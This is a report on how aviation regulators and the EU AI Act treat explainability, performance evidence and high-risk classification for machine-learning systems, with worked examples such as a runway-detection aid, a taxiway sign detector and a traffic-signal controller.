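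A light aircraft two kilometres from the runway, descending at the usual angle of three degrees, is about 100 metres above the ground. At 70 knots it will reach the runway in under a minute, so the pilot has no time to read.

The best explanation for the pilot may be an outline, drawn over the camera image, of what the network has identified as the runway. If the outline lies on the parallel taxiway, the pilot can see the mistake at once by comparing it with the view through the windscreen. The outline doesn't show why the network chose the taxiway, but the pilot can break off the approach without knowing that. A developer needs to know which features of the image led to the error, and would also want to know whether other airports have the same layout.

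An outline can also meet the validity objective fairly easily, provided that the guidance uses exactly the runway position shown on the screen. If the manufacturer instead added a separate program to draw the outline, the outline could be in the right place while the guidance led somewhere else, giving the pilot a clear, timely but false explanation. An outline also becomes a weaker explanation as visibility falls, because the pilot can see less to compare it with when the camera's help would be most useful.

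Some checks for the domain warning are simple. If the manufacturer designed the aid for daylight, the system can compare image brightness with a fixed limit. Snow on the runway is harder to detect, because every pixel may be within the permitted range while the scene as a whole resembles nothing in the training data. The monitor therefore has to check the distribution of inputs as well as the range of each value. Timing also matters, because a warning three kilometres out lets the pilot continue by eye or go around calmly, while the same warning just above the ground may dangerously distract them.

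The confidence figure is the closest EASA's objectives come to expressing trust as a number, and an outsider with access to the records could check it. If the aid reported 99 per cent confidence on 1,000 approaches, it should have been wrong on about ten. If it was wrong on 80, the figure was far too high. This check only measures past performance under the recorded conditions, so it is weak evidence of how the aid will perform in its first winter of flying in snow.

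EASA wants recordings for continuous safety monitoring and for accident investigation, which require different data. Monitoring needs a modest amount of data from every flight, such as how often the domain warning appeared, while an accident investigator needs nearly everything from one flight, including how the pilot responded to any warning. A manufacturer that stored only monthly averages could detect a decline across the fleet but couldn't reconstruct what happened during a particular bad landing.

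### Whether the explanation helps

EASA argues for operational explainability on the assumption that explanations improve what pilots and controllers do. The first benefit for end users that it lists in Issue 2 is that explanations help build trust. Building trust is a doubtful aim on its own, because users may trust a system too much. EASA recognises this danger in its 2026 paper, where it also says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

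A convincing test of explanations would have to include bad advice. Suppose two groups of air traffic controllers each receive 100 suggestions for keeping aircraft apart, 80 sound and 20 unsafe, and only the second group sees explanations. The first group accepts 64 sound suggestions and 8 unsafe ones, while the second accepts 76 sound and 14 unsafe. The explanations have raised the number of correct decisions, including rejections of unsafe advice, from 76 to 82, but they have also nearly doubled the number of unsafe suggestions accepted.

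These figures are invented, but they show why trust questionnaires and overall accuracy scores are not enough. A certifier should also ask for separate results on how often controllers accepted wrong advice and how long they took to decide. An explanation that improves judgement but takes ten seconds to read may help controllers plan traffic half an hour ahead but be too slow to help them prevent an imminent collision.

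### When the black box stays closed

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to make a black-box system transparent enough to meet every assurance and human-factors objective. Its fourth building block, AI safety risk mitigation, addresses the remaining risk. The applicant first identifies what the other measures don't cover, then decides whether the system needs an extra layer of protection.

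For the landing aid, such a layer could be a conventional program that compares the network's runway position with a satellite position and a database of runways. If the two differ by more than a set distance, the program removes the guidance and signals the pilot to continue without it. Nobody has to know why the network was wrong, but the engineers have to show that the checking program works, that it doesn't share the network's weaknesses, and that the pilot can manage without the guidance. The last condition is easy to meet on a clear day, when the pilot can see the runway.

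This is close to the black-box approach of Durand and colleagues. EASA allows mitigation for residual risk but is stricter, because it still expects the applicant to make the system's inner workings understandable as far as practicable. A manufacturer could not skip learning assurance and rely on a monitor alone.

EASA reasons similarly about AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, such as software that helps engineers prepare certification documents. A tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does need qualification if they rely on that output in safety-related work without such verification. Here too, checking the result can partly replace understanding how the software produced it.

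### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would set different limits on AI. In Halldale's article, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI held to the same standards as any other aviation system and humans to remain the sole decision-makers. It also warns that an AI system may fail to give an answer at the edge of its design domain, or produce a false one without any warning to the user.

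EASA partly answers the pilots' concerns in the same article. It agrees that operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene, and it points to operational explainability, the initial limit on criticality and monitoring in service. The domain warning directly addresses the pilots' fear of silent failure, but its reliability depends on the monitor that triggers it.

Two disagreements remain, over authority and opacity. The association cautions against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, but Level 2 gives AI limited authority under supervision. EASA will tolerate some opacity if other measures contain the risk, whereas the association's wording, taken literally, would exclude a neural network even where a simple monitor could catch its errors.

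EASA has the better argument on opacity, at least for functions with a dependable fallback. If a conventional check removes bad guidance in time, a pilot gains little from losing a useful runway detector because nobody can interpret its weights. The association's position is stronger where no fallback exists, because an unexplained error then reaches the aircraft directly, and a confidence figure from the same network is poor protection. EASA's current limit on criticality means the two sides disagree less in practice than in principle, but the disagreement will grow if EASA relaxes that limit.

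The association also raises a problem with explanation duties, which is that recording enough to explain an event means recording what the pilots did. It wants protection against punitive or commercial use of that data, and would allow its use only with pilots' collective consent. Investigators have good reason to want full records, but crews who expect punishment may be less willing to cooperate with the monitoring EASA relies on.

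### Explanations with nobody on board

Operational explainability assumes that a person can act on the explanation. In announcing Proposed Issue 3, EASA (2026) says that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present".

At Level 3B nobody is there to receive an explanation in time, so the duty to explain applies almost entirely to development and the period after operation. Certifiers would need stronger evidence before use, because no pilot can notice that the outline is on the taxiway. Investigators would have no crew to interview and would depend on the recordings alone.

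Level 3A has a different weakness, because the remote supervisor sees the aircraft only through a communication link. If the link fails, the supervisor loses both the explanation and the means to intervene, and the aircraft in effect operates at Level 3B until the connection returns. An applicant who relies on remote supervision to justify a system's safety would therefore have to show that the system remains acceptably safe without supervision for as long as an outage might last. EASA suggests that other aviation authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and it is clearly not realistic when the supervisor has lost the link.

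## United States aviation: the FAA roadmap and an emergency braking example

The FAA also expects to approve learned software in aircraft. It takes one project at a time, agrees with the company on what evidence would be enough, and plans to write general guidance once it has experience of several projects. EASA instead published its objectives before approving anything. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's approach "applications-first" and EASA's "standards-first".

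The FAA's main statement of this policy is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. An advisory committee had recommended a roadmap two years earlier because companies did not know what the FAA would accept.

### Existing rules first

The first of the roadmap's seven guiding principles is to use existing aviation rules except where they prove inadequate. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA expects them to work for learned software too. The more detailed guidance falls short for neural networks because it relies on traceability, which they lack.

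Three more principles are to introduce AI gradually, begin where the risk is low and rely on industry standards. The FAA sorts risk by assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could do, and by a "safety continuum", which reflects how much risk society accepts from each kind of flying. Scheduled airlines are at the strict end of the continuum, and experimental aircraft and small drones are at the other. A system whose failure could cause a loss of control would normally need level A on an airliner, but level D may be enough on a small drone. Engineers can learn from drone projects how to document a training set, but they learn little about whether a network could meet an airliner's target, which may be a million times stricter.

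Another principle limits the roadmap to safety and leaves wider social questions aside. Bias still matters where it affects safety. The FAA gives the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. Its designer would have to show that it works for all pilots.

The FAA also wants people to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a person. It believes a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a colleague would, and may be unsure who is responsible. The FAA says responsibility moves from the operator to the designer when automation takes over a task. EASA describes its Level 2 systems as cooperating or collaborating with the pilot and holds the pilot accountable for the operation, so the two regulators differ on responsibility as well as vocabulary.

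### Learned and learning systems

The remaining principle separates "learned" AI, which finishes training before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Like EASA, the FAA expects new assurance for each retrained version of a learned system.

For a learning system, the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA suggests this may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification, and gives it low priority. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. For now, this has much the same effect as EASA's bar on learning in operation.

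At an industry panel in October 2025, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation said that regulators and industry should define a way to update trained models periodically without full recertification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

### Explanation and trust

In its roadmap, the FAA acknowledges that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. The agency then looks for other kinds of assurance, and it does not require anyone to explain a particular decision. The roadmap lists explainability as a research subject, but its timetable includes no date or deliverable for it.

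Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the principle on personification more strictly than the roadmap does. They write that certification will require AI decisions to be traceable to requirements, and people to be able to understand or oversee those decisions. The roadmap makes designers accountable for their systems, and it says elsewhere that traceability cannot extend to a learned model.

Pilots come closest to receiving an explanation, because the FAA wants them to have a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions. Pilots can acquire this general knowledge in training. EASA also wants explanations of individual outputs in time to act on them.

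The FAA says its roadmap "avoids mentioning trust in AI" because assuring safety is the designer's job. The roadmap therefore offers no trust score, which prevents anyone from mistaking users' confidence in a system for evidence that it is safe. However, users trusting a system too much is still a hazard.

The FAA is exploring three "Overarching Properties" as an alternative to explanation. Intent means that the stated requirements capture what people want from the system. Correctness means that the system meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything the system does beyond the requirements causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI because nobody can list everything a network has learned to do beyond its requirements. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026),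 a report in the US transport department's research repository, applies the three properties to a learned system at level A. It is a research study and does not mean the FAA is ready to approve such a system.

### Progress since 2024

The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024 and to publish its first position papers, which would record settled policy on particular uses of AI, in early 2026. It does not appear to have released any of these by early December 2026, and the roadmap still seems to be in its first version. Other recent announcements concern the government's own use of AI. The DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) covers work by the department's staff. In November, the FAA's administrator said the agency was exploring AI for certification projects, Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford*.

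Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, asked the FAA to consider a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only level D. Collins described the network and the conditions it was designed for, the origin and preparation of the training data, the training procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records what a particular applicant must show and how. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the work took more than a year and was meant to test the certification process, because the function itself was not new.

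This case was favourable partly because its risk was low and partly because the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers could presumably run that algorithm on any input to get the right answer and compare it with the network's output. A camera system has no such reference, so somebody has to label each picture.

### The joint standard

A shared industry standard may bring the two regulators' approaches closer together. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee from their AI groups, G-34 and WG-114. The committee, which includes contributors from manufacturers, universities and authorities, is writing a single standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, for learned models, which existing standards do not adequately cover.

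*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before use, and only up to level C, so a manufacturer cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a stricter level.

The committee defines a machine learning constituent as the model and the data processing needed to run it. Ordinary standards apply to everything else. For the constituent, the manufacturer has to set system-level requirements for performance and data quality, follow a controlled development process, and show that the constituent meets the requirements. The severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and which documents the manufacturer must produce.

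The presentation's main claim is that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, the central evidence is a measured error rate below an agreed limit. The first issue leaves out human factors, which the committee is covering in a separate report, so it will not specify what a pilot needs to know about an output. The first issue also treats data links as hardware that fails at random, like sensors and memory chips. That assumption fits a worn connector better than a network outage, which could cut off many aircraft at once.

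Publication of ED-324 has slipped twice. EUROCAE originally aimed for December 2025, and the presentation gave a date of June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. One SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The accompanying use cases are listed for June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may not have official examples to follow.

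### From a hazard to a detection rate

A performance-based standard needs a way to decide how good a model has to be. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a figure for the model performance required in an aircraft emergency braking system. Pai works at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor KBR, and his work has informed the joint committee.

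The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. If it detects one, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area, such as a one-way taxiway or a road. It can also brake automatically, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning. Pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves.

The calculation starts from the hazard:

1. Because the pilots are the main protection, an earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues rated a missing warning as minor. The limit for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours, or 10⁻³ per hour.
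2. That assessment used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, to divide the permitted failures among their possible causes. Signs missed by the network received 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. An average flight encounters two signs. Pai therefore halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The next step is to convert this limit into a requirement for single frames. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. If the system has to start detecting the sign at 85 metres, it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to raise a useful warning. In that time the network examines 12 frames, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.

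The system therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more frames. If p is the chance of failure on any one frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign is:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 frames fail. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so a network that misses the sign in a tenth of all frames would be good enough. The chance of a missed sign is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000.

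The choice of formula can change whether a design meets the limit. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different approximation and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections required instead of six. Under Pai's formula, that combination would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Pai also calculates how many test pictures the developers need. The measured miss rate will differ somewhat from the true one, so he allows an error, ε, of 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. He sets the permitted chance of a larger error, δ, at one in 1,000. A standard statistical bound then gives the number of samples:

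n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 26,393

These have to be independent pictures from conditions that represent real use. Twelve consecutive frames of one sign do not count as twelve samples.

### What the calculation assumes

Pai assumes that the camera works, is properly calibrated and captures the scene faithfully, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that processing the video adds nothing misleading. He also assumes that nothing else in view resembles a no-entry sign. The calculation covers only missed signs, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic. A system that warned the crew at every junction could meet all of these detection targets, but pilots could learn to ignore its warnings.

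The miss rate must also stay constant. If an airport replaces its signs or the aircraft starts flying to snowier places, the rate measured in testing may no longer apply. Frames differ even within one approach, because the sign looks nearly 30 per cent larger at 66 metres than at 85.

The most important assumption is that the network's failures on different frames are independent, which Pai acknowledges is not true. The frames show the same sign from almost the same place within about a second, so if low sun or a dirty lens makes the network miss the sign on one frame, it will probably miss it on the next. The table keeps the average miss rate at 0.1 and changes only how the failures are grouped.

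| How the 12 frames fail | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| In pairs | 0.0013 | 6 times |
| In groups of four | 0.028 | 140 times |
| All together | 0.1 | 500 times |

These groupings are artificial, but the problem also arises with less extreme ones. Suppose that low sun behind the sign makes the network miss it in every frame on one approach in 100, and that on the other approaches the network misses 9 per cent of frames independently. Its average miss rate would be about 10 per cent, so it would still pass the test on single pictures, but it would miss about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

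Pai answers that independence is assumed only to set the requirements. Engineers must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent frames, and against the limits on both missed signs and missed pictures. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the sign-level test essential. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, engineers would need about 15,000 representative encounters without a missed sign (by the usual rule, three divided by the limit). That is fewer than the 26,393 independent pictures, and the result does not depend on how frames within an encounter are related. The figure of 0.1 is therefore best treated as a target for developers, since meeting it would not prove that the system is safe.

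Assuming independence also makes much stricter targets look easy to meet. Joby has demonstrated an aircraft that stops by itself for an obstacle on a taxiway. If such a system replaced the pilots' lookout, a missed sign would probably count as major or worse. A major rating would make the limit 100 times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁶ if the other shares stayed the same. According to the formula, the network would only have to reduce its miss rate from 12.4 per cent of pictures to about 6 per cent, but a direct test would require 1.5 million encounters without a missed sign.

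### Performance evidence or an explanation

Ford argued at the panel that certifiers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. He said pilots care that it works and that it alerts them if it fails. This is a strong argument for the sign detector. An outsider with the test data could check the miss rate, while a heat map of the pixels that influenced the network might look convincing but be wrong. An explanation on the cockpit display also wouldn't help with the most dangerous error, a missed sign, because the network would produce no warning to explain.

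The same problem weakens another of the panel's arguments. Durand said that if a model fails, surrounding layers of hardware and software should detect this, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. But the braking system cannot distinguish a missed sign from a taxiway without one. Detecting the error would require a separate source, such as an airport map with the position of every sign.

Wes Ryan, a Northrop Grumman engineer who spent 20 years at the FAA, told the same panel that the difficulty is proving predictability, not performance. No two camera images of a sign are identical, so certifiers need to predict how the network will respond to images that nobody has tested. Ford would reply that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which is true but of limited use when the images are new.

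The case for understanding the model is strongest here, because engineers who cannot observe enough rare failures need another reason to believe they are rare. Even the 1.5 million encounters for a major failure would require a huge test programme, and the billion-hour target for catastrophic failures is far out of reach. If engineers discovered that the network recognised signs mainly by their red colour, they could deliberately test faded signs, red vehicles and evening light instead of waiting for those conditions to turn up in a random sample. They might also discover why failures cluster, a pattern that is not visible in an average miss rate.

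Such knowledge would not supply the missing number, though, because engineers could fully understand one weakness without knowing how many others remain. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to test and where to add protection than for showing that a system meets its target.

For the braking system as Pai defines it, performance evidence can reasonably replace an explanation because a missed warning is a minor failure, the pilots are also looking out, and the system can be tested directly. None of these conditions would hold for a system that had to stop the aircraft by itself with nobody watching. The FAA's timetable includes a proposed industry standard for validating learned software as a black box, "where black-box strategy is adequate", but the agency has set no date for it and does not say which systems would qualify.

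## The EU AI Act: when an autonomous system counts as high-risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duty to explain its system depends on whether the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems have to meet requirements on logs, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, although for most vehicles other laws impose these requirements. Unlike aviation, which has five severity classes, the Act does not grade high-risk systems by severity, so a lift's machine-learning door controller and the software steering a full bus would get the same label.

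The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI in fields as different as exam marking and surgery. The European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, rewrote a central definition and changed how the Act treats machinery.

### The Article 6 test

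Article 6(1) contains the test for products. A system is high-risk if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Is the AI system a product in its own right, or a safety component of a product?
2. Does one of the product laws listed in Annex I cover that product?
3. Does that law require a third-party conformity assessment, in which someone other than the manufacturer checks the product before it goes on sale?

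Most disputes are likely to concern the term "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them, whatever the manufacturer intended. The omnibus adds that software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

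The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply both criteria to examples. Lane-assistance software is a safety component if it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision, even if the carmaker sells it as a comfort feature. Software that directs a farm machine's chemical spraying may also be a safety component, because it could fail to allow for people nearby. Farm drone software that only forecasts crop yields is not a safety component.

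The guidelines count loss of availability and delayed responses as failures and apply the test to software supplied as a remote service. Obstacle-recognition software on a distant server could therefore be a safety component, and a network outage would count as a failure. The danger must be more than theoretical, but the guidelines set no maximum failure rate comparable to aviation's limits per flight hour.

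A manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by choosing an easier assessment procedure. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission still treats such products as meeting the third condition. The omnibus confirms that manufacturers may still choose their procedure, so a high-risk product may reach the market without outside assessment. It also excludes from the high-risk category products that need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

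These guidelines date from May 2026, before the omnibus, and do not appear to be final yet. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why most vehicles are outside the main rules

Annex I divides the product laws into two sections. Section A covers lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment and several other products. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in these products. Section B covers road and farm vehicles, railways, marine equipment, parts of civil aviation and, since July 2026, machinery.

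Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost the whole Act. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 still apply. Articles 102 to 109 amend older transport laws, generally by requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules under those laws. A carmaker therefore has no logging duty under Article 12 itself, and will have a corresponding duty only when vehicle law contains one.

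The EU chose this indirect route because these sectors already have their own approval systems. For aviation, the European Parliament and Council cite the sector's "technical and regulatory specificities" and want to avoid interfering with its existing authorities and procedures. This aim is reasonable because an aircraft maker answering to both EASA and a separate AI authority might receive conflicting instructions about the same flight computer.

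However, this arrangement is weaker than applying the Act directly. Requirements that must be taken into account need not be copied, and under the omnibus the transport laws are expected to incorporate them only "in due course". The instruction also covers only Articles 8 to 15, which leaves out the duties of organisations that use AI systems and the right to an explanation in Article 86.

Annex I lists the EU's aviation regulation only as far as it concerns drones, but Article 108 amends that regulation's provisions on aircraft in general. The amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components under those provisions. The omnibus adds the same requirement to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI are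 meant to carry out this requirement, so the Act can influence the software in piloted airliners, which Annex I does not cover.

### The separate list in Annex III

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system can fall under Annex III even if no product law covers it and no outside assessment is required. A provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons.

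The infrastructure entry matters most for autonomous systems. It covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

The infrastructure examples on the European Commission's AI Act help site apply the term "safety component" more narrowly than the product guidelines do. In one example, a robot that patrols a heating plant has no safety function because it can only detect problems, not intervene. Under the product guidelines, detecting dangerous situations is itself a safety function. The two sources also seem to disagree about software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. One possible explanation is that classification in the infrastructure examples depends on whether a system protects directly and what other safeguards remain in place. But another example on the site classifies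 a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, although it also only detects. A company with a monitoring product could therefore find an official example to support either classification.

### Four systems put through the test

Only one of the following four systems will come directly under Articles 12 to 15.

| System | Route | High-risk? | Articles 12 to 15 apply directly? |
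|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless shuttle | Annex I, Section B: vehicle law | Yes | No |
| Factory robot with a learned person detector | Annex I, Section B: machinery law | Yes | No, because of the omnibus |
| Certified drone with learned collision avoidance | Annex I, Section B: aviation law | Yes | No |
| Traffic-signal controller | Annex III: critical infrastructure | Yes, if it can change the signals | Yes |

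The shuttle's driving software is a safety component because its failure could cause a crash. A public authority also has to approve the vehicle type before sale. The detailed requirements come from vehicle approval rules. A separate program that chose the cheapest time to charge the battery would not be high-risk, unless its failure could create a danger such as a fire.

Suppose the factory robot has a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person entering the work area. The product guidelines use this as an example of a safety function. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also lists protective devices that detect people, which manufacturers can assess themselves only with harmonised standards, and the draft guidelines treat this category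 as high-risk too. The camera system could therefore be high-risk even if its manufacturer argues that a network frozen before sale does not evolve.

Until the omnibus, machinery was in Section A, so the robot would have come under the AI Act directly. The European Parliament and Council moved it to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the Act's provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. This instruction is much firmer than the one for cars and aircraft, which has no deadline. In the meantime, the existing safety requirements for machinery still apply, although EUROGIP (2026), a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that there are no harmonised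 standards on AI under the machinery law.

EASA must certify the design of the drone in the table before the drone may fly. This certification presumably satisfies the third-party condition, and a failure of the collision avoidance software could kill somebody. The same software on a small drone that needs no outside assessment might not be high-risk under Article 6(1), because the test depends on which products each sector's rules require to be checked.

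Classification depends heavily on what a system can do, as traffic-signal control shows. The European Commission regards software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as having a direct effect on road safety, but a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes does not qualify. A manufacturer could object that its software only lengthens or shortens green phases, while conventional electronics prevent two conflicting directions from getting green at once. In that design, most errors would only delay drivers. The Commission partly answers this objection in one of its examples, where it lists gridlock that obstructs ambulances among the dangers of a malfunction.

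The rather strange result is that Articles 12 to 15 will cover software that times a junction's traffic lights but not software that drives a shuttle through the junction. The Act also lets providers of critical infrastructure systems, including the traffic-light software, assess their own compliance without an outside examiner.

### What Articles 12 to 15 require

In the Act's terms, the company that makes the signal controller is the provider, and the city that uses it is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties in these articles and has to design the system so that the city can supervise it.

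Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. A traffic-light controller's log might show that it extended a green phase at 08:14, along with the sensor readings at that moment. The article does not require a record of why the model selected that action. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a city noticed after a year that a junction had become more dangerous, it might have no early logs left for comparison.

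Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions supplied with it must cover its purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, and the human oversight it needs. The article does not specify a method of explanation, so the provider could display the queue lengths behind each decision, build a simpler model that the city's engineers can follow, or describe in the manual what each output means.

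It is debatable whether a complete black box could comply. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider might conclude that a system without this ability has nothing to describe. Article 14 makes that position harder to defend because it requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. But an engineer may be able to interpret "extend green by eight seconds" correctly without knowing how the network arrived at eight. In that case, the Act would require less than EASA's objectives on operational explainability.

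Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. No engineer can approve every light change in a city, so oversight would mostly mean watching for unusual patterns and switching a junction to a fixed timetable when necessary. Article 14 leaves room for this kind of supervision because it requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

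Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum figure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, which an outsider with suitable data could check. If the provider states that its cameras count waiting vehicles correctly 97 per cent of the time, the city can send somebody to count the vehicles and compare the results. A matching result would be evidence that this one function is trustworthy, but it would not show how often a miscount leads to danger.

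The same article comes closest to a rule for network failures, requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. For example, a controller that received its sensor data over a mobile network could return to fixed timings when the data stopped. The article does not prescribe that solution or set a time limit for reacting to an outage.

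Unlike EASA, the Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning while in use. Article 15 requires their developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects the input it learns from. For example, a traffic-light controller that repeatedly gave a side street too little green time might divert drivers elsewhere, then learn from the lower traffic that the street needed even less.

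### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it does not cover any of the four systems. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

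Article 86 does not cover the shuttle, robot or drone because their high-risk status comes from Annex I. The signal controller is listed in Annex III, but the article expressly excludes critical infrastructure. A passenger injured when the shuttle brakes for a shadow would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article, and neither would a driver who crashed because of faulty signals. They might obtain evidence under other laws, through a court case or an official investigation.

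The exclusion probably reflects the kind of harm lawmakers had in mind. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview illustrates the problem of untraceable decisions with a hiring decision and an application for public benefits. In both, an organisation judges a particular person, who needs reasons to contest the outcome, whereas controlling a traffic light does not usually involve judging individuals.

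That justification is weaker for systems that rank road users. The Commission's infrastructure examples include a signal system that can give some road users priority over others. If cyclists discovered that a controller consistently made them wait longer than lorries, Article 86 would not oblige the city to explain why. For safety-critical systems in general, the Act's explanation duties serve deployers and authorities much more than the people who could get hurt.

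### Dates after the omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The omnibus postponed both:

- From 27 July 2026, the amendments to the transport laws in Articles 102 to 109 apply, so the Commission already has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules.
- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to systems listed in Annex III, including the signal controller.
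- From 2 August 2028, they apply to systems classified through Annex I.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include many signal controllers, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

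The omnibus also lets member states permit real-world tests of Section B systems under national frameworks that protect people's health, safety and rights. A country could then let a company test a shuttle against requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15 before vehicle law includes them.

### Vague duties and missing standards

Nannini and colleagues criticise coarse notions of explanation, and their criticism applies well to Article 13. They suggest the vagueness arises partly because policymakers treat explanations mainly as a way to manage risk, and partly because it is unclear whether organisations can feasibly provide them. They warn that vague duties invite ethics-washing, in which a company appears responsible without changing much. They recommend that policies address how usable explanations are and hold the people who provide them accountable.

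Their review covered the 2021 draft of the Act. The final version added Article 86 but kept the draft's central phrase about interpreting output almost unchanged. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis (2024) calls explainability one of the principles underpinning the Act, but says the exact techniques and requirements are "still to be determined and tested in practice". He considers explainability necessary for effective supervision, because authorities cannot easily enforce rules on decisions that nobody can explain.

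The usual defence, and a good one, is that a law should state the required result and leave the method to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily. If the Act had required a heat map for every image classifier, companies would now be producing heat maps even if the maps did not reflect what the network did. A signal controller and a medical scanner also need different explanations, and a single article could hardly specify both.

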